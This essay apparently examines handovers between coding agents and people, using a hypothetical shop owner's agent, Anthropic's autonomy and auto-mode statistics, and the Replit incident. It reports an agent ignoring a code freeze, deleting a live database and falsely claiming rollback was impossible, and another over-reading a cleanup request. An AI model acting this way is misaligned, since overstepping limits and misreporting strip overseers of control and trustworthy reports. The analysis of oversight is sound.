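Suppose Lena, who runs an online shop, asks a coding agent to add a way for customers to choose a delivery day. The agent proposes to add a field to the customer database, change the account page, run the tests and update the live site. Lena edits the plan so the agent works only on a test copy, and says she will update the live site herself.

The agent adds the field and changes two files, but one of the 14 tests fails. It changes the date format twice without success, starts another test run, concludes that it lacks a password for the delivery service, and asks Lena to take over. Each test run emails a confirmation to the customers in the test copy, and 12 of the addresses are real.

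If the agent only reported "blocked by missing password", Lena would go looking for a password while more emails went out. She needs to learn, in this order:

1. A second test run is under way and will email the customers again unless she stops it.
2. The first run emailed 12 real customers, which nobody can reverse.
3. One test still fails. Changing the date format did not help, and the missing password is only a guess.
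4. The agent added one field to the test copy and changed two files, all of which she can undo.

The agent can report the emails only if it has noticed them, so a log of outgoing messages would be a safer source than its own summary.

Lena stops the run and replaces the real addresses with invented ones. She then finds that the delivery service numbers the days from Monday, while the agent's code numbers them from Sunday. She corrects the numbering, removes Sunday from the menu because the courier doesn't work that day, and returns control to the agent.

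The agent can find the lines she changed by comparing the files, but it can't learn her reasons that way. It might assume she left out Sunday by mistake and restore it. It also needs to discard its guess about the password. Yan and colleagues cite experiments in which wrong earlier steps in a model's context made its later steps less accurate, except in the tested models that reasoned before answering. They also cite work in which outside feedback, including feedback written by people, helped models repair code, though how much it helped depended on the quality of the feedback. A sentence from Lena about the numbering might therefore save the agent several wrong attempts.

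Lena's changes also differ in how widely they apply. Mirsky and colleagues distinguish feedback about a particular action from feedback about a mistaken goal, a general preference or the limits of acceptable help. The numbering change applies wherever the code uses this delivery service. Sunday should stay off the menu until the courier's timetable changes, and the ban on real addresses should cover every future test. An agent that stored only the edited lines would lose these distinctions, and Lena would have to correct it again next month.

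### How often people approve, interrupt and answer

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people gave the company's coding agent, Claude Code, more freedom as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted.

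Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users replace step-by-step approval with monitoring and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the rate per turn doesn't show how closely people watch. If experienced users' turns averaged 20 actions and new users' averaged 10, experienced users interrupting 9% of turns would interrupt 0.45 times per 100 actions, while new users interrupting 5% of turns would interrupt 0.5 times. Experienced users are also those who chose to keep using the product, so some may have worked this way from the start.

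The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests some progress, since the language models that Shaikh and colleagues tested hardly ever took the initiative when they needed to. However, Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moments. The table gives the most common reasons why the agent stopped and why people interrupted it, as classified by Claude.

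| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the person interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or access | 12% | To take the next step themselves | 7% |
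| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

In most interruptions, then, the person did not take over the agent's work. In the largest group, the person repaired common ground by telling the agent something it had missed, which requires following the work closely enough to notice the gap.

People were less involved in more complex tasks. Across agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% in highly complex ones. Only 0.8% of all actions appeared irreversible, but at that rate a task with 200 actions would contain one or two on average. The number probably varies widely between tasks, since an agent that emails customers will take far more irreversible actions than one that edits files on a test copy.

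All these figures come from one company and rely partly on its own model's judgements. They cover late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code still asked for approval by default. Claude Code is also used mainly for software work.

### Why repeated approval requests lose their value

An approval request can protect a person only if they read it and are willing to refuse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), although the same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them.

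Anthropic suggests that many people approve individual actions by reflex and look harder at plans. The two rates alone don't establish this, because a plan contains more to object to. If each step had an independent 3% chance of being unwelcome, a 16-step plan would contain at least one unwelcome step 39% of the time. Both rates could therefore occur even if people read actions and plans with equal care.

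In an experiment, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. During each session, the vendor replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

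The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users and may have been less careful. Testers who reached 50 requests before the dangerous one may also have been faster and less attentive from the start, which could explain some of the decline. Still, 13.6% is so low that real users would have to be several times as careful for approval to be a reliable safeguard.

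Much of the problem is that nearly all approval requests are harmless. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests, one of them dangerous, and each takes 15 seconds to read properly. The person would need 50 minutes to find the one bad action, and each harmless request would give them more reason to think that reading is a waste of time. If the agent asked only about the ten riskiest actions, and the dangerous one was among them, the person would need two and a half minutes. A request helps only if the person treats it as new information, as with the operator of Tong's warehouse robot.

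People also write rules that let certain commands run without approval. In June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written such rules, and many of the rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Someone who writes a broad rule to avoid tedious requests to run tests may also lose the chance to refuse a deletion.

An agent may go beyond what a person approved, even when that person considered the approval carefully. In one of Anthropic's internal examples, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a project). The agent prepared to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Anthropic also found that its automated safety check sometimes treated approval of one action as permission for a similar one. A request that named the target and the extent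 of the permission would make such misreadings less likely.

#### Replacing most approvals with a check

In August 2026 Anthropic made an "auto mode" the default on several of its plans. In this mode, an automated check reviews the agent's actions, lets safe ones proceed and blocks risky ones. The check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment, or 89%. The testers refused only six that it would have allowed, so adding their refusals would have raised the total only to 943.

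Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of the sessions in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that approval fatigue is real and that the automated check is a better solution than constant approval requests. But he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims, and he prefers to deny agents access to data and tools that could do harm.

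If auto mode's check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking for manual approval. Auto mode spares people most of the harmless requests, but by the time the agent asks, they may not have followed the session for hours. Like a driver who has been reading, they have to work out what is happening before they can judge a request. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

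Reviewers may also lose the knowledge they need. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, the analyst Fern Halper gives the example of call centres where AI agents pass difficult cases to people. If the agents also do the work that once trained junior staff, fewer people will be able to resolve those cases. This is her opinion rather than a measured effect, but the concern is reasonable because better-timed requests can't help a reviewer who no longer understands the work.

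### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had spent about nine days building an application by describing what he wanted in ordinary language. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", an instruction to change nothing. The agent still ran destructive commands after some of its database queries returned no results.

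The freeze was an instruction in a conversation, and nothing outside the agent enforced it. Two days later Lemkin complained publicly that there was no way to enforce a freeze on such services, and by his account the agent broke another freeze within seconds. SaaStr mentions eleven warnings in capital letters about the freeze. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes the remark about eleven warnings after describing how the agent had filled a database with 4,000 fictional people, so it is unclear which instruction Lemkin had repeated. In either case, repeating the instruction did not stop the agent from violating it.

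He also didn't know that the application under development and the live one shared a database. SaaStr had assumed they used separate ones, so he had no reason to ask. An approval request with only the words "update the database" might not have helped, because he could have thought it referred to a test copy.

When Lemkin then had to take over, the agent falsely told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, was impossible. Lemkin later found that the rollback worked. The Stack pointed out that, according to Replit's own introductory documentation, rollbacks covered database changes.

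SaaStr describes the agent's false claim about the rollback as deception, but adds that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so the claim could also have been a confident guess. Either way, it could have led Lemkin to start rebuilding the data by hand or to overwrite something that the rollback needed. The agent's explanation that it had "panicked" deserves no more trust than that claim, since the agent also produced it after the event.

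Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim. That is sensible, but a person in an emergency may not know which claims to challenge. A better design would take the facts about backups and completed actions directly from the system's records and let the agent explain them.

Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, improving its rollback tools, giving the agent access to the documentation and working on a mode in which the agent can plan without changing anything. SaaStr welcomed these changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a true freeze. Separating the databases seems the most important change, because it works even if the agent misunderstands or ignores an instruction. Yan and colleagues, who also discuss the case, call permissions and separate environments the first line of defence and leave the remaining decisions to human supervision.

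### Records of what the user wants and who has promised what

Technical limits can't determine what an agent should do in every case. Lena's agent had permission to run the tests that emailed her customers, and it would not have learned from a list of permissions that she meant to update the live site herself. In their November 2026 report for the multi-agent research community, Mirsky and colleagues argue that current agents often lack what they need for such cases, namely an explicit model of the user that they can revise and a record of who is responsible for what.

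A language model can give a plausible account of what someone wants, then fail to keep to it or to correct it when new evidence arrives. An explicit model of the user's intent would store each assumption with its evidence and how certain it is. For the request about old branches, it might contain the entry "means local copies only: likely, not confirmed". The agent could then see that it should ask before deleting anything on the server, and the user could correct the entry.

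Mirsky and colleagues make a similar complaint about authority. Users usually specify the result they want far more clearly than the decisions they want to keep. Software that connects agents and tools may coordinate their actions without establishing who is responsible for each part, or how the plan should change if one party can't do theirs. Mirsky and colleagues want systems to store commitments alongside the progress of the task. When Lena returns control, the record might look like this:

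| Commitment | Who holds it | State |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests again and report the result | Agent | Open |
| Update the live site | Lena | Waiting for the tests |
| Apologise to the 12 customers | Lena | Open |
| Use no real addresses in tests | Agent | Permanent, unless Lena changes it |

Without the second entry, the agent might update the live site as soon as the tests passed, or each might assume the other had done it. The record also affects what happens after a failure. If the tests fail again, the agent should tell Lena, because her part depends on them, whereas many systems would just call the model again. Mirsky and colleagues trace these ideas to older research on teamwork, including Grosz and Kraus's SharedPlans, which they think developers of language-model agents have neglected.

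The opposing view is that better models and interfaces will make such mechanisms unnecessary. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, stays within its authorised scope better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Amelia Glaese, a research executive at OpenAI, told reporters that the company had taken particular care to teach the model to stay within what the user intended (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Anthropic's staff also seem to have needed to intervene less as its agent improved. Between August and December 2025, their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

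These accounts come from the companies that make the models. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Axios cautioned that it was not yet clear how well the model could handle advanced real-world tasks without critical errors or new safety concerns.

The Replit case only partly supports Mirsky and colleagues. Lemkin had stated the freeze plainly, so a richer model of his wishes would have added little. Recording the agent's commitment to the freeze would have helped only if something had enforced it. Better interfaces and permissions address that failure more directly. The request about old branches is a better argument for an explicit user model, but a more capable language model might also notice the ambiguity and ask.

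Records also take effort to maintain. People who approve 97% of requests may not read a list of the agent's assumptions about them either, and an error could persist because the list looks official. Some of the 22 systems that Feng and colleagues examined already let users inspect and edit the agent's memory. Mirsky and colleagues report no experiment on whether explicit records improve handovers. A useful experiment would give the same language model the same tasks with and without the records, transfer control partway through, and count forgotten steps, unauthorised actions and corrections that people had to repeat.

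The case for recording commitments seems stronger than the case for modelling the user's mind. A good language model may infer from context what a user wants, though this is often uncertain. Who agreed to update the live site is a fact that nobody should have to infer again. The record of that agreement also has to survive changes to the agent. Lou and colleagues point out that a model update, new tools or a change in memory can make the "same" agent behave differently between sessions, sometimes without the user's knowledge. If that happened overnight, Lena's understanding of the agent might be out of date by morning, but the record would still list the live site as her responsibility.
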